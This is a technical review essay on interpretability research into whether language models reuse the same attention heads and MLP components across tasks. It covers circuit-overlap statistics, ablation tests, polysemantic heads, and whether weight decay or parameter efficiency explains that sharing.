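Under EAP-IG, ablating another task's components hurt a task almost as much as ablating its own. RelP gave a slightly larger gap between the two, but nearly all of it came from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points each. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani also tested features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations, on Gemma-2-2B. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron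 circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

The small gap for whole components is weaker evidence about heads than it appears. Ablating about 20 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks removes most of the network's processing, so any task would probably fail. Ablating circuits that consist largely of the same blocks will therefore do similar damage to every task, even if the few heads in those circuits are specialised. Li and Subramani did not repeat the test with heads alone, which a comparison with the studies of reasoning steps would need.

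Addition was an exception. In a stricter version of the test, Li and Subramani kept only components that appeared for every prompt, and split each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared part did the most damage. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. So analysing whole components can detect specialisation, at least when it is this strong.

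The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When Li and Subramani compared the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, the index was only 0.23. If overlap were just a property of the network, two methods applied to one task should agree better than one method applied to two tasks. A likely reason they don't is that EAP-IG gives high scores to MLP blocks on almost any task. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits.

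Overlap between tasks was also lower with RelP, at about 0.38, and fell almost to zero when a component had to appear for every prompt. The EAP-IG figures mostly changed little under the same restriction. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their circuit extraction method, threshold, tie-breaking rule and random baseline. Without these details, a figure such as 78% is hard to interpret.

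### General machinery and coarse counting

In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, half of all the MLP blocks in the model. The researchers suggest that such blocks do work that any text requires, such as storing knowledge and turning tokens into useful internal vectors, but they did not examine what these 14 do.

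One of the three shared heads, in layer 4, is an attention sink. A head's attention weights have to sum to one even when no token is relevant, and in many models some heads put most of the weight on the first token. At the last position of the prompt, this head put 76% of its attention on the marker that begins every text and about 10% on the body of the prompt. Its presence in all six circuits reveals little about how the model adds numbers or answers science questions. The head in layer 15 did the reverse, with 74% on the body of the prompt, including the digits in addition problems and the names in the Mary-and-John sentences. The third head, in layer 9, divided its attention about equally between the two. (These figures come from 16 prompts per task and show where the heads attend, not what they write.)

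The circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report for this model also let us compare overlap with chance separately for attention heads and MLP blocks. Two tasks' circuits shared about 30 components on average. Given the number of MLP blocks in each circuit, at most 17 or 18 of the shared components can have been MLP blocks, so at least 12 must have been attention heads.

| Unit in Llama-3.2-3B | Number in the model | Average number in a circuit | Overlap expected by chance | Average overlap of two circuits |
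|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 672 | 38 | 2 | at least 12 |
| MLP blocks | 28 | 20 | 14 | at most 18 |
| MLP neurons | 229,376 | 2,092 | 15 | 104 |

Picking 20 of the 28 MLP blocks at random would therefore produce most of the overlap in MLP blocks. The overlap in heads is at least six times the chance level, although the calculation doesn't correct for depth or for a scoring method that might favour certain heads on every task. The overlap in neurons is about seven times the chance level, even though the shared neurons make up under 3% of the neurons in either circuit. A low Jaccard index for neurons can therefore be as far from chance as a high one for components.

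Counting whole MLP blocks also creates a problem for the efficiency explanation, because every neuron in a block has its own weights. If addition uses one group of neurons and Boolean logic uses another, the two tasks share a block but the overlap saves no parameters. The neuron results suggest that this is often the case, but they don't establish it, because a task's neuron circuit leaves out most of the neurons that matter for any single prompt, and some of those could serve several tasks.

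Excluding what all circuits share doesn't always change the measured overlap much. In their 2025 study of ten language tasks in five models, Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit. But they measured overlap in connections rather than components, and the median index was only 0.11. It fell to 0.10 when they excluded everything that all the circuits shared. Overlap was higher between similar tasks. The name task, the colour task and a task about which box contains which object had an average index of 0.27, and the index was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to.

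Overlap still needs a baseline when heads are divided into smaller units. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares subspaces, the sets of directions that a component uses, and notes that even random subspaces overlap. By its formula, two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space have an average overlap of a quarter. The study therefore counts an overlap as significant only if it exceeds 99% of the overlaps between random subspaces of the same sizes.

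### Testing one task's components on another

Overlap treats a component as either in a circuit or out of it, regardless of how much it contributes. A more direct approach is to test one task's circuit on another task. Hanna and colleagues did this in 2025 by running each task with only another task's circuit intact. They divided their ten tasks into formal ones, such as grammatical agreement, and functional ones, such as tracking objects or comparing years. Circuits recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance between formal tasks and 14% between functional tasks, but only 1% to 5% between tasks of different kinds. The overlap figures had not shown a clear division between the two groups. One weakness of the test is that another task's circuit can do well partly because it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

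Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used prompts of repeated symbols to select eight heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model. They then ablated those heads while the model read a set of reports and judged which of two statements had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Because the researchers did not reselect the heads for the second task, the result shows directly that these heads contribute to both tasks.

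The random sets matter here because removing heads may do more damage at some depths than at others. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) uses a similar control in its study of models whose training conflicts with information in the prompt. Ablating random heads from the upper half of the network changed the outcome measure by −0.03 to 0.02 on average, while ablating the selected heads changed it by −0.31 to −0.83.

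An experiment that ablates one reasoning step's heads during another step would need the same control, plus an unrelated task to exclude heads that the model needs for everything. The pool of 400 heads in Llama-2 7B has not passed such a test, and general-purpose heads could account for much of it. The GPT-2 Medium overlap is harder to dismiss as an artefact, because it consists of heads alone, far exceeds chance and largely disappears between less similar tasks.

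### Sharing and generalisation

Li and Subramani also question whether to treat overlap as a defect. Training may favour operations with many uses, and these could help a model generalise. They give the example of in-context learning, which probably works because a model can apply the same operations for finding and linking information in contexts it has never seen. A model with a separate mechanism for each kind of context would have none to apply to a new kind.

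This benefit of sharing would be separate from saving parameters. A network with thousands of spare heads could still generalise better with one copying mechanism than with a hundred narrow ones, so sharing need not decline as networks grow, whereas the efficiency explanation predicts that it should. Li and Subramani also raise the possibility of a decline, suggesting that models larger than the ones they tested, which had at most 4 billion parameters, might have room for circuits that are both consistent within a task and distinct between tasks. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, and none of their six tasks required the model to write out several steps of reasoning.

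## Whether a shared head does one job or several

The heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for both names and colours seem to copy the word they attend to in each task. A head could also serve two tasks by performing a different operation in each. Both cases count as reuse, but they save parameters in different ways.

A head that copies any word can serve many tasks if other components direct it to the right word. The network stores the copying operation once, and the head doesn't have to store anything more for each further use. Combining two unrelated operations in one head also saves a head, but both have to fit into the same four matrices and may interfere with each other. The head has only one set of attention weights at each position, so if it attends to two positions for two purposes, it mixes the information from them.

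### What packing can cost

Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, worked out this cost for one pair of tasks. A single attention layer reads a list of n whole numbers between 1 and M. One linear readout has to recover the smallest number from the layer's output, and another has to recover the largest. A head that supports only one of these tasks needs about 8 ln M dimensions, so two small heads can support both. A single head that supports both must satisfy

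d · (1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min(⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋)

where d is the dimension of the head's value vectors, p is the number of binary places in their entries and ℓ is the greatest length a vector may have. The left side is roughly the number of bits it takes to write down one value vector. For a list of 20,001 numbers between 1 and 100 million, the right side is about 10,000. A head that finds only the minimum needs 148 dimensions and about 680 bits, so two separate heads need some 1,360 bits between them, while a shared head needs at least 10,000. For short lists the theorem has little force. With 201 numbers the right side is at most 100, which is less than the minimum-finding head uses by itself.

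The conflict comes from the attention weights, since each number has a fixed attention score in this setting. If the scores rise with the size of the number, the largest numbers dominate the average and the smallest is hard to recover. If the scores fall, the reverse happens. Mixing rising and falling scores doesn't help much, because any long sequence of scores contains a long subsequence that only rises or only falls.

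Hsu and Xu's proof applies when a head must support two tasks on the same text at the same time. If the two tasks arise in different kinds of text, the head can attend differently in each and may avoid most of this disadvantage.

### Heads with unrelated jobs

One of the first well-documented examples combines both kinds of reuse in a single head. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or 1 into 2. The researchers found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The strongest one in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, works on numbers, days, months and letters.

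This looks like one operation applied to many inputs. Before the head acts, the model's first MLP block converts each word into a vector that partly separates the word's place in a series from the series itself. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a number's last digit from these vectors, and it was then right for 94 of 102 items from other series. But the common format is incomplete. By adding and subtracting the directions for last digits, the researchers could often make the head treat one month as another, but this failed for days and letters.

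The same head also completes acronyms. After "Microsoft Test Manager (", for instance, it helps the model predict "MT". Gould and colleagues measured how much the head reduces prediction error on 128 random passages of training text. Succession accounted for 38% of the reduction, and 29% fitted none of their categories. The remaining third came from acronyms, copying, and cases where the right word was a later item in the series but not the next one. Those last cases probably belong to the same operation as succession, because the head generally favours later items over earlier ones, but acronyms are harder to explain that way.

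Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to estimate how many attention heads do more than one job. For each layer of GPT-2 small, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the layer's attention output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they perform at least two different tasks.

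Researchers used ablation to confirm that one head, number 2 in layer 10, does more than one job. Its features suggested that it copies digits (as when "Image 2/8" precedes "Image 5/8") and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links. The researchers wrote test texts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 separately. Ablating head 2 did the most damage on both tasks.

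For the other heads, the 90% estimate depends on human judgement about which features are related, because a single operation can produce many features. In a small two-layer model, the same team found hundreds of features that each continue a repeated phrase with one particular word. Anyone who missed the common pattern would count these as hundreds of jobs. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked some single-purpose heads in this way. But checking only ten features can also miss a rare second job, so the 14 candidates may not be single-purpose.

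Their study also describes two heads that look like duplicates but differ. Both are induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, and both continue repeated text, but one does this mostly when at least two words in a row match. When the researchers altered real examples so that only one word matched, that head's average attention to the expected word fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43. GPT-2 small uses separate heads for these similar operations, so it has not merged everything it might have. Whether the operations count as one job or two depends on how finely one describes them.

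### Operations spread over several heads

A head may contain several operations, and an operation may also extend over several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both possibilities under the name attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained a replacement for every attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small units replaced each layer's 12 heads, with only 64 active at any token. Each unit writes to the residual stream in a single direction.

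The researchers then measured how much each original head contributed to each unit's output, and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more than three. In their main text, He and colleagues say about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which fits this count only if "several" means three or more. One unit, which continues repeated phrases with the word "you", draws almost equally on two induction heads in layer 5. Ablating either head would presumably weaken this operation without removing it, so a study that scores whole heads could assign both to the task, or neither, depending on its cut-off.

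The number of these units is not a natural count of jobs either, because He and colleagues chose it in advance. They also restricted each unit to one output direction, so an operation that copies any name will tend to appear as many units. Groups of 64 units share the weights that determine where they attend.

Reuse also appears at this finer scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, one unit responds to numbers ending in 4 when they are the second number in an addition. It is also active in division by 4 and in a sentence about a football team's 4-4-2 formation. This looks like one small operation that serves several purposes, which is the kind of sharing that saves parameters.

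### The same heads under different instructions

Another approach is to hold the text constant, change the task and see what the same heads do. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) used prompts that describe a small network of links between three invented names, here called A, B and C. Each prompt states whether there is a link from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One instruction asks whether the links from A to B and from B to C are both present, forming a path, and another asks whether there is a direct link from A to C. Since the facts are identical, any difference in the heads' behaviour must come from the instruction.

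In five models, the researchers selected three heads at increasing depths. They raised and lowered an earlier head's output by a fixed amount and measured the effect on later heads. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled, from 0.011 to 0.024, when the instruction changed from the path to the direct link. Its influence on the second head went from −0.015 to almost zero.

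The pair then looked more closely at Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, using two simpler instructions. One told the model to say whether the link in fact 1 was present, and the other did the same for fact 2. They left the written instruction unchanged and edited the residual stream in an early layer, adding the average difference between its values under the two instructions. This made both models answer the other question. Counting edits in both directions, the answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers, while random edits changed no answers.

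The heads also switched. Mohapatra and Bassett measured how much each head's output changed when a fact went from absent to present, and each fact's share of the total response. The table shows how the edit affected the two later heads when the written instruction was about fact 1.

| Model | Head | Rise in fact 2's share of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | second | 79 percentage points |
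| Gemma-2-9B | third | 97 percentage points |
| Qwen3-14B | second | 69 percentage points |
| Qwen3-14B | third | 92 percentage points |

These heads could behave this way with only one operation. They could be passing on whichever fact the question is about, with earlier components determining which fact that is. The name movers in GPT-2 small handle names in much the same way.

The edit also changed the heads' effects on later components. The pattern of these effects moved towards the one the models show when the instruction actually asks about fact 2, and the squared distance between the two patterns fell by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen. To see how much this matters, the researchers predicted the third head's response to a change in the second, using either measurements from the model's current state or an average of the two states. Using the current state reduced the squared error by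 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen, so at least for this prediction, the second head's effect on the third was much the same in both states in Qwen.

Part of the difference lies outside the head whose influence is being measured. Mohapatra and Bassett used versions of the two models fine-tuned on such problems. They asked the models whether two links were both present, and added the same change to the second head's output in different contexts. The third head's squared response was larger when the fact in question could affect the answer than when it could not, by a factor of 1.4 in Gemma and 1.5 in Qwen. A head can therefore seem to have a new role because the components that receive its output are in a different state.

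The experiment provides less evidence about how much the models depend on these heads. When the researchers restored the second or third head to its output from before the edit, they undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the shift in the answer, so most of the shift must depend on other parts of the model.

### The same task in different words

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, kept the task the same and changed the wording of the prompt. A prompt can ask for the capital of Japan in a sentence, or it can list "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" for the model to continue. The researchers translated the outputs of attention heads into vocabulary words. They used the term "lexical task heads" for heads whose outputs matched words for the task rather than the answer, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms.

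Across 17 simple tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two styles of prompt shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. The criterion was lenient, because a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. But unrelated tasks often used different heads under the same criterion, so leniency alone doesn't explain the overlap. Earlier researchers found that another set of heads that carry information about the task mostly differs between the two styles. The amount of sharing between two prompts therefore depends on which function of the heads is compared.

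One head in layer 16 produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name the maker of a product. It could be described as having two jobs, or as having the single job of producing the category the question asks for. To test what such heads contribute, Yang and colleagues took the average outputs of the lexical task heads from one of two prompt styles, scaled them up and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which gives no task. Outputs from either style raised the model's accuracy at naming capitals by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming currencies, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share some of these heads.

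This test distinguishes shared heads whose outputs are interchangeable, as found across the two styles of prompt, from shared heads whose outputs differ, as found across related tasks. Overlap figures count both kinds together. Either kind could still perform a single general operation, since a copying head also produces different outputs for different names. To show that a head performs two unrelated operations, researchers would also need to show that no common rule connects its inputs to its outputs.

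### When sharing depends on the choice of unit

Some apparent sharing comes from dividing the network into the wrong parts. Neuroscientists test whether two functions have separate machinery by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the system impairs only the first function and damage to another part impairs only the second. Ma and colleagues' results for retrieval and recall in Qwen3-8B meet this standard, but their results for Llama-3.1-8B do not, because suppressing the retrieval heads also impaired recall.

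Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) turned the test into a numerical index in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They ablate part A and then part B, and record how far accuracy drops on each task. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if that is negative. If ablating part A lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on the first task and 5 on the second, while ablating part B lowers it by 40 on the second and 10 on the first, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

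The researchers applied this to recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating one internal vector. Their networks had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. In one task the network has to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in another it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. These two have no computation in common. The researchers looked for separate parts in three ways. They assigned whole neurons to each task, they rotated the space of activity so that each part could be a set of directions across many neurons, and they allowed a more flexible linear change of basis that can also stretch and skew the space. They did this for networks with two different activation functions:

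| Parts assigned to each task | Index, softplus networks | Index, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a change of basis reveals that the two tasks use separate mechanisms, which can fail independently. Ablating individual neurons does not reveal this separation. Most neurons take part in both tasks, so counting shared neurons would suggest heavy reuse.

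Saha and colleagues found that even a flexible map cannot separate every pair of tasks. They paired the strong-stimulus task with a version that adds a delay, and with a version in which the network has to ignore a second set of stimuli. Both tasks in each pair require the same comparison. Even in the most favourable setting, the index stayed at or below 0.002 in the tanh networks and 0.052 in the softplus networks. In other networks, trained to judge either motion or colour, the learned maps reached an average of 0.26, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored below 0.001. The method can therefore distinguish tasks that only occupy the same neurons from tasks that share a computation.

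The evidence for language models is less direct. The researchers separated grammar from meaning in the models' internal vectors, but they checked the result by searching for similar sentences rather than by ablation. A change of basis is also not always necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do.

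How many parameters two operations share in an attention head depends on the choice of basis. What a head writes depends on the product of its output and value matrices, and rotating the head's internal dimensions leaves that product unchanged. Suppose that after some rotation, one operation in a Llama-2 7B head used 60 of the 128 dimensions and an unrelated operation used the other 68. The head would be active in tasks that use either operation, and ablating it would impair both. But each operation would have its own value and output parameters, and the two would share at most the parameters that determine where the head attends. The network would be fitting two operations into a head of fixed size rather than using the same weights for both. The main studies of reasoning steps patch or ablate whole heads, so they can't distinguish this arrangement from a single operation that serves both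 steps.

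## The argument that sharing saves parameters

If one attention head serves ten reasoning steps, the network stores one set of weights where it might have stored ten. The efficiency explanation turns this saving into a cause by adding some assumptions about training:

1. Engineers fix the number of parameters before training starts.
2. Several sub-processes need similar operations, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying what followed it.
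3. If one head performs such an operation for all of them, the network can use its other heads for something else.
4. Those other uses lower the training loss, the measure of prediction error.
5. Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Together, these premises are supposed to imply that training favours networks that share heads. Engineers do build models with a fixed number of parameters, and there is good evidence that different tasks need similar operations. Merullo and colleagues point to induction heads, to heads that attend to the previous word, and to heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word. Each kind of head performs a narrow operation but contributes to tasks that don't obviously need it.

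The closest thing to a published version of the argument seems to be one sentence in an appendix to *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers traced how Vicuna-33B, a chat model based on Llama, solves small puzzles, such as completing "Mary has a kind of" with "animal" after being told that John has an apple and Mary has a dog. They compared the circuits for eight tasks, three of which have an affirmative sentence to complete. Six attention heads play the same role in all three, while the heads that produce the final word differ. The researchers call this reuse "highly parameter-efficient" and add that the model reuses heads as much as possible for similar tasks.

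Ni and colleagues' tables suggest that the model could reuse more heads. When the sentence is negative (Mary *doesn't* have a kind of something), an entirely different group of heads helps the final heads find the answer. More importantly, calling reuse parameter-efficient describes its effect, and Ni and colleagues did not test whether the saving is why the model reuses heads. Neither Dutta and colleagues nor Li and Subramani propose parameter saving as the cause of the overlap they found.

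### How much sharing saves

A head has 4 × d × d_head parameters, or about 2.1 million in Llama-2 7B. If one head fills k roles that would otherwise need a head each, the saving is

(k − 1) × 4 × d × d_head − cost of routing − cost of interference

Routing requires parameters because other components have to direct the head to the right place for each role. Interference between roles also requires parameters if the network needs extra weights to correct the resulting errors.

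Suppose that each of the ten steps in Llama-2 7B needed 40 heads, a number chosen only for illustration. Ten separate sets would have 400 heads and 839 million parameters, while one shared set would have 84 million parameters. Sharing would therefore save 755 million parameters, or about 11% of the model, before subtracting the two overheads.

Routing probably takes few parameters by comparison. A neuron in one of this model's MLP blocks has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 parameters, so one head has as many parameters as about 170 neurons. Sharing a head still saves parameters if the network can direct it to each additional role with fewer than that many neurons. Interference between steps of a written answer should also be mild, because the steps occur at different token positions and a head never has to handle two of them at once.

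The result depends much more on how many heads a step needs. The pruned versions of Llama-2 7B used about 400 heads at a step. Ten separate sets would take 4,000 heads, and even one set for each of the three kinds of step would take 1,200, but the model has only 1,024. If a step needs 400 heads, some sets must overlap, whatever training favours. However, the figure comes from removing heads from a trained network, and a network with separate sets might need fewer per step.

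Nguyen and colleagues found that, for each of three decisions in Llama-3.1-8B, 30 attention heads accounted for most of the effect. If the three sets of heads had been fully separate, merging them into one set of 30 would have freed 60 heads. At about 1.3 million parameters each, those 60 heads make up only 1% of the model.

### Saving parameters without saving computation

In a trained transformer, sharing a head between steps saves no computation, because every head runs at every token anyway. Engineers could save both parameters and computation by building a network with fewer heads, but running the same weights more than once per token saves only parameters. *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models* (2024) describes weight sharing as a technique that "decouples computation and parameters". If engineers give two heads in different layers the same matrices, the model stores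 one set but still runs both heads.

A different design saves both parameters and computation. In *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021), some layers reuse attention weights that the network has already computed instead of computing their own. Performance stayed about the same with fewer parameters. Versions that used the saved parameters for extra layers did best. They had 13 and 26 layers, and as many parameters as the two standard sizes of Google's BERT, which have 12 and 24 layers.

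These results support the assumption that a network can use freed parameters to improve its performance. But the engineers decided where to remove parameters and where to add them, and the efficiency explanation requires that training produce a similar allocation without their intervention.

### Training does not count parameters

The training loss contains no term for the number of parameters, so making a redundant head idle does not lower the loss by itself. Saving parameters can influence training only if the network can use the freed weights to lower the loss in another way, or if something penalises the weights themselves.

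Experiments on small networks show that training doesn't minimise the number of heads a network uses. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained transformers to follow chains of associations, as in "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?" Three of the networks had 12 layers with one head per layer. Each used four heads to solve the problem, although three would have been enough, and most of its other heads did nothing useful.

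Muşat also trained a network with 24 layers, again with one head each, on chains of four links. The network first learned to follow one link, using heads in layers 14 and 21. A head in layer 22 then used the output of these two to follow the second link, and heads in layers 23 and 24 built on all three to follow the rest. The network reused the earlier heads even though it had plenty of others. It probably did so because of the order in which it learned, since the targets in this experiment rewarded it for each link, and Muşat's networks failed to learn when they were rewarded only for the end of the chain.

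A network may also fail to share even when sharing would clearly save weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with separate inputs and outputs. Both sums used the same operation and the same range of numbers, so one adding mechanism could have handled both. To find the weights that each sum depended on, the researchers froze the trained network and learned a mask that removed as many weights as possible while keeping that sum correct.

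The two sums used mostly different weights. In a feedforward network, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on it to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on whether the operations are alike. They suggest that routing is hard to learn because the same weights have to both move the information and transform it.

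This result is evidence against a general tendency to share components, but it applies less directly to reasoning steps. The feedforward network had different input weights for a and c, so it would have needed to learn to route both pairs of numbers to the same place. In a transformer, attention already does much of this routing, and a head that learns to copy a fact at one step is immediately available at the next. The transformer lacks this advantage when two steps need the same operation in different layers.

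### Three versions of the argument

The assumption that training favours saving parameters can mean at least three things. These differ in why a duplicate head would be a disadvantage and in what should happen to sharing when a network has more heads than it needs.

| Version | Why a duplicate is a disadvantage | Expected effect of many spare heads |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity is scarce | It occupies a head that could lower the loss elsewhere | Less sharing |
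| A penalty favours cheap solutions | Its weights add to the penalty | Sharing continues |
| Training favours short descriptions | It makes the network's method longer to describe | Sharing continues |

The scarce-capacity version is closest to the numbered argument. Using weights for a second copying head means forgoing the reduction in loss that they would bring in their best other use. That reduction is zero if some heads are idle anyway, but it is probably above zero in most language models, because larger models generally predict text better than smaller ones, which suggests that the smaller ones were short of some resource. Experiments that vary network size can test this more directly.

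Even when capacity is scarce, gradient descent may not produce the sharing that would save parameters. It makes small changes to the current weights and doesn't compare a network with two copying heads to another with one. If two specialised heads have to perform worse before one of them can do both tasks, training may leave them separate. Scarcity would matter more early in training, when several tasks compete for heads that have not yet specialised.

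The version about short descriptions doesn't require scarcity or an explicit penalty. A network that uses one copying rule everywhere is simpler to describe than a network with ten rules, and training might have a built-in preference for simple solutions. Theorists have found preferences of roughly this kind in simplified settings. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) cites a proof that in a single attention layer, training separate query and key matrices implicitly keeps their product simple, in the sense of having a small sum of singular values. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions.)

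A preference for simple matrices does not imply a preference for one mechanism over two. The networks that learned addition twice are a counterexample to any strong preference for fewer mechanisms, since describing addition once is shorter than describing it twice. Muşat's three 12-layer networks are also counterexamples, because they found quite different four-head solutions to a problem that three heads can solve.

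### What weight decay favours

The version of the argument that involves a penalty is the easiest to make precise, because engineers add the penalty deliberately. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step. In its simplest form, it is equivalent to adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, so training with weight decay favors small weights.

The best evidence that such a penalty can change a network's mechanism comes from research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces strong outputs from small weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are.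 With enough examples, the rule becomes the more efficient circuit, and weight decay slowly shifts the network towards it.

The researchers predicted from this that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a small enough set of examples, because memorising would then be more efficient. The network did go back to memorising. They also predicted, and found, that some networks would stop at middling accuracy on new examples when the training set was near the size at which the two circuits were about equally efficient. One such network reached 83%.

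These experiments study two competing solutions to one task, rather than one head with several roles. Efficiency here means small weights, not few parameters. Applying the idea to sharing requires working out how much a head adds to the penalty.

What a head writes depends on the product of its output and value matrices, W_O W_V. Take the simplest case, a head that reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another with strength s. If the two matrices have sizes a and b, then ab = s, and the penalty is proportional to

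½(a² + b²)

which is smallest when a = b = √s. The minimum is s. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove a general version. At any minimum of the penalised loss, the penalty on the two matrices equals the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values. So the cost of what a head writes grows in proportion to its strength.

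Suppose two reasoning steps both need this operation at strength s. One head of strength s could serve both. Two specialised heads, each active at only one step, would each need strength s, for a total strength of 2s. Two identical heads, both active at both steps, would need only s/2 each because their outputs add up in the residual stream, so their total strength would be s, the same as for one head.

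The query and key matrices change this result. They determine how sharply a head attends, and a copy with half-strength queries and keys would spread its attention more widely and read the wrong words along with the right one. Each copy therefore needs its own query-key part at full strength. If this part costs t, the totals are as follows:

| Arrangement | Cost of writing | Cost of attending | Total |
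|---|---|---|---|
| One shared head | s | t | s + t |
| Two identical heads, both used at both steps | s | 2t | s + 2t |
| Two specialised heads, one for each step | 2s | 2t | 2s + 2t |

The weight decay penalty for one shared head is therefore s + t lower than for two specialised heads, but only t lower than for two identical heads. Weight decay can push a network towards sharing and still leave duplicates in place, especially if t is small. The table assumes that attention adds the same penalty in a shared head as in a specialised one. The shared head's advantage shrinks if it needs extra routing, or stronger queries and keys to find the right word at both steps.

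The saving also depends on the two steps needing the same operation. If a head combines two unrelated operations that read and write in separate directions, the product has the singular values of both, and their penalties add. Combining unrelated operations in one head therefore saves nothing on the writing side, but it would be worthwhile if capacity were scarce, because it would free a whole head.

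A theorem by Varma and colleagues implies that the penalty for duplicating a circuit depends on how the circuit's output scales with its weights. They consider circuits that give the same outputs on the training data, and assume that multiplying all the weights of a circuit by c multiplies its output by c^κ. The penalty for a circuit of strength w is then proportional to w^(2/κ). For a product of two matrices, κ is 2, so the penalty is proportional to strength, as derived above. If κ is below 2, the penalty is lowest when several circuits share the output, and if κ is above 2, it is lowest when the most efficient circuit produces all of it. A signal that passes through the value and output matrices of two heads in a row has κ = 4, so two half-strength copies of that path would have a 41% higher penalty than one full-strength copy. By this reasoning, training should duplicate long circuits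 less readily than single heads.

Some evidence suggests that these calculations apply to Llama-2 7B, the model in which Dutta and colleagues found shared heads. Meta trained it with a weight decay of 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues examined its weights and found that the sum of squares and the nuclear norm almost coincide across its heads, as the theory predicts for a network trained long enough under this penalty.

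But the penalty may be too weak to matter much. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and found that a weight decay of 0.1 noticeably reduced the number of directions the attention matrices effectively use. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the measurement on a more modern model with a billion parameters and found that, at 0.1, the matrices used nearly all their directions. Even a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual setting, left the value-output product almost unchanged, though it roughly halved the number of directions in the query-key product.

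If weight decay doesn't remove weak directions within a head, it is unlikely to remove whole duplicate heads, unless all those directions are useful. Han and colleagues also note that weight decay used to limit the effective capacity of networks that saw the same data many times. Large language models often see their data only once, and weight decay now mainly keeps their training stable. Grokking, by contrast, happens long after a network has fitted its training examples, when the training loss does little to counteract the penalty.

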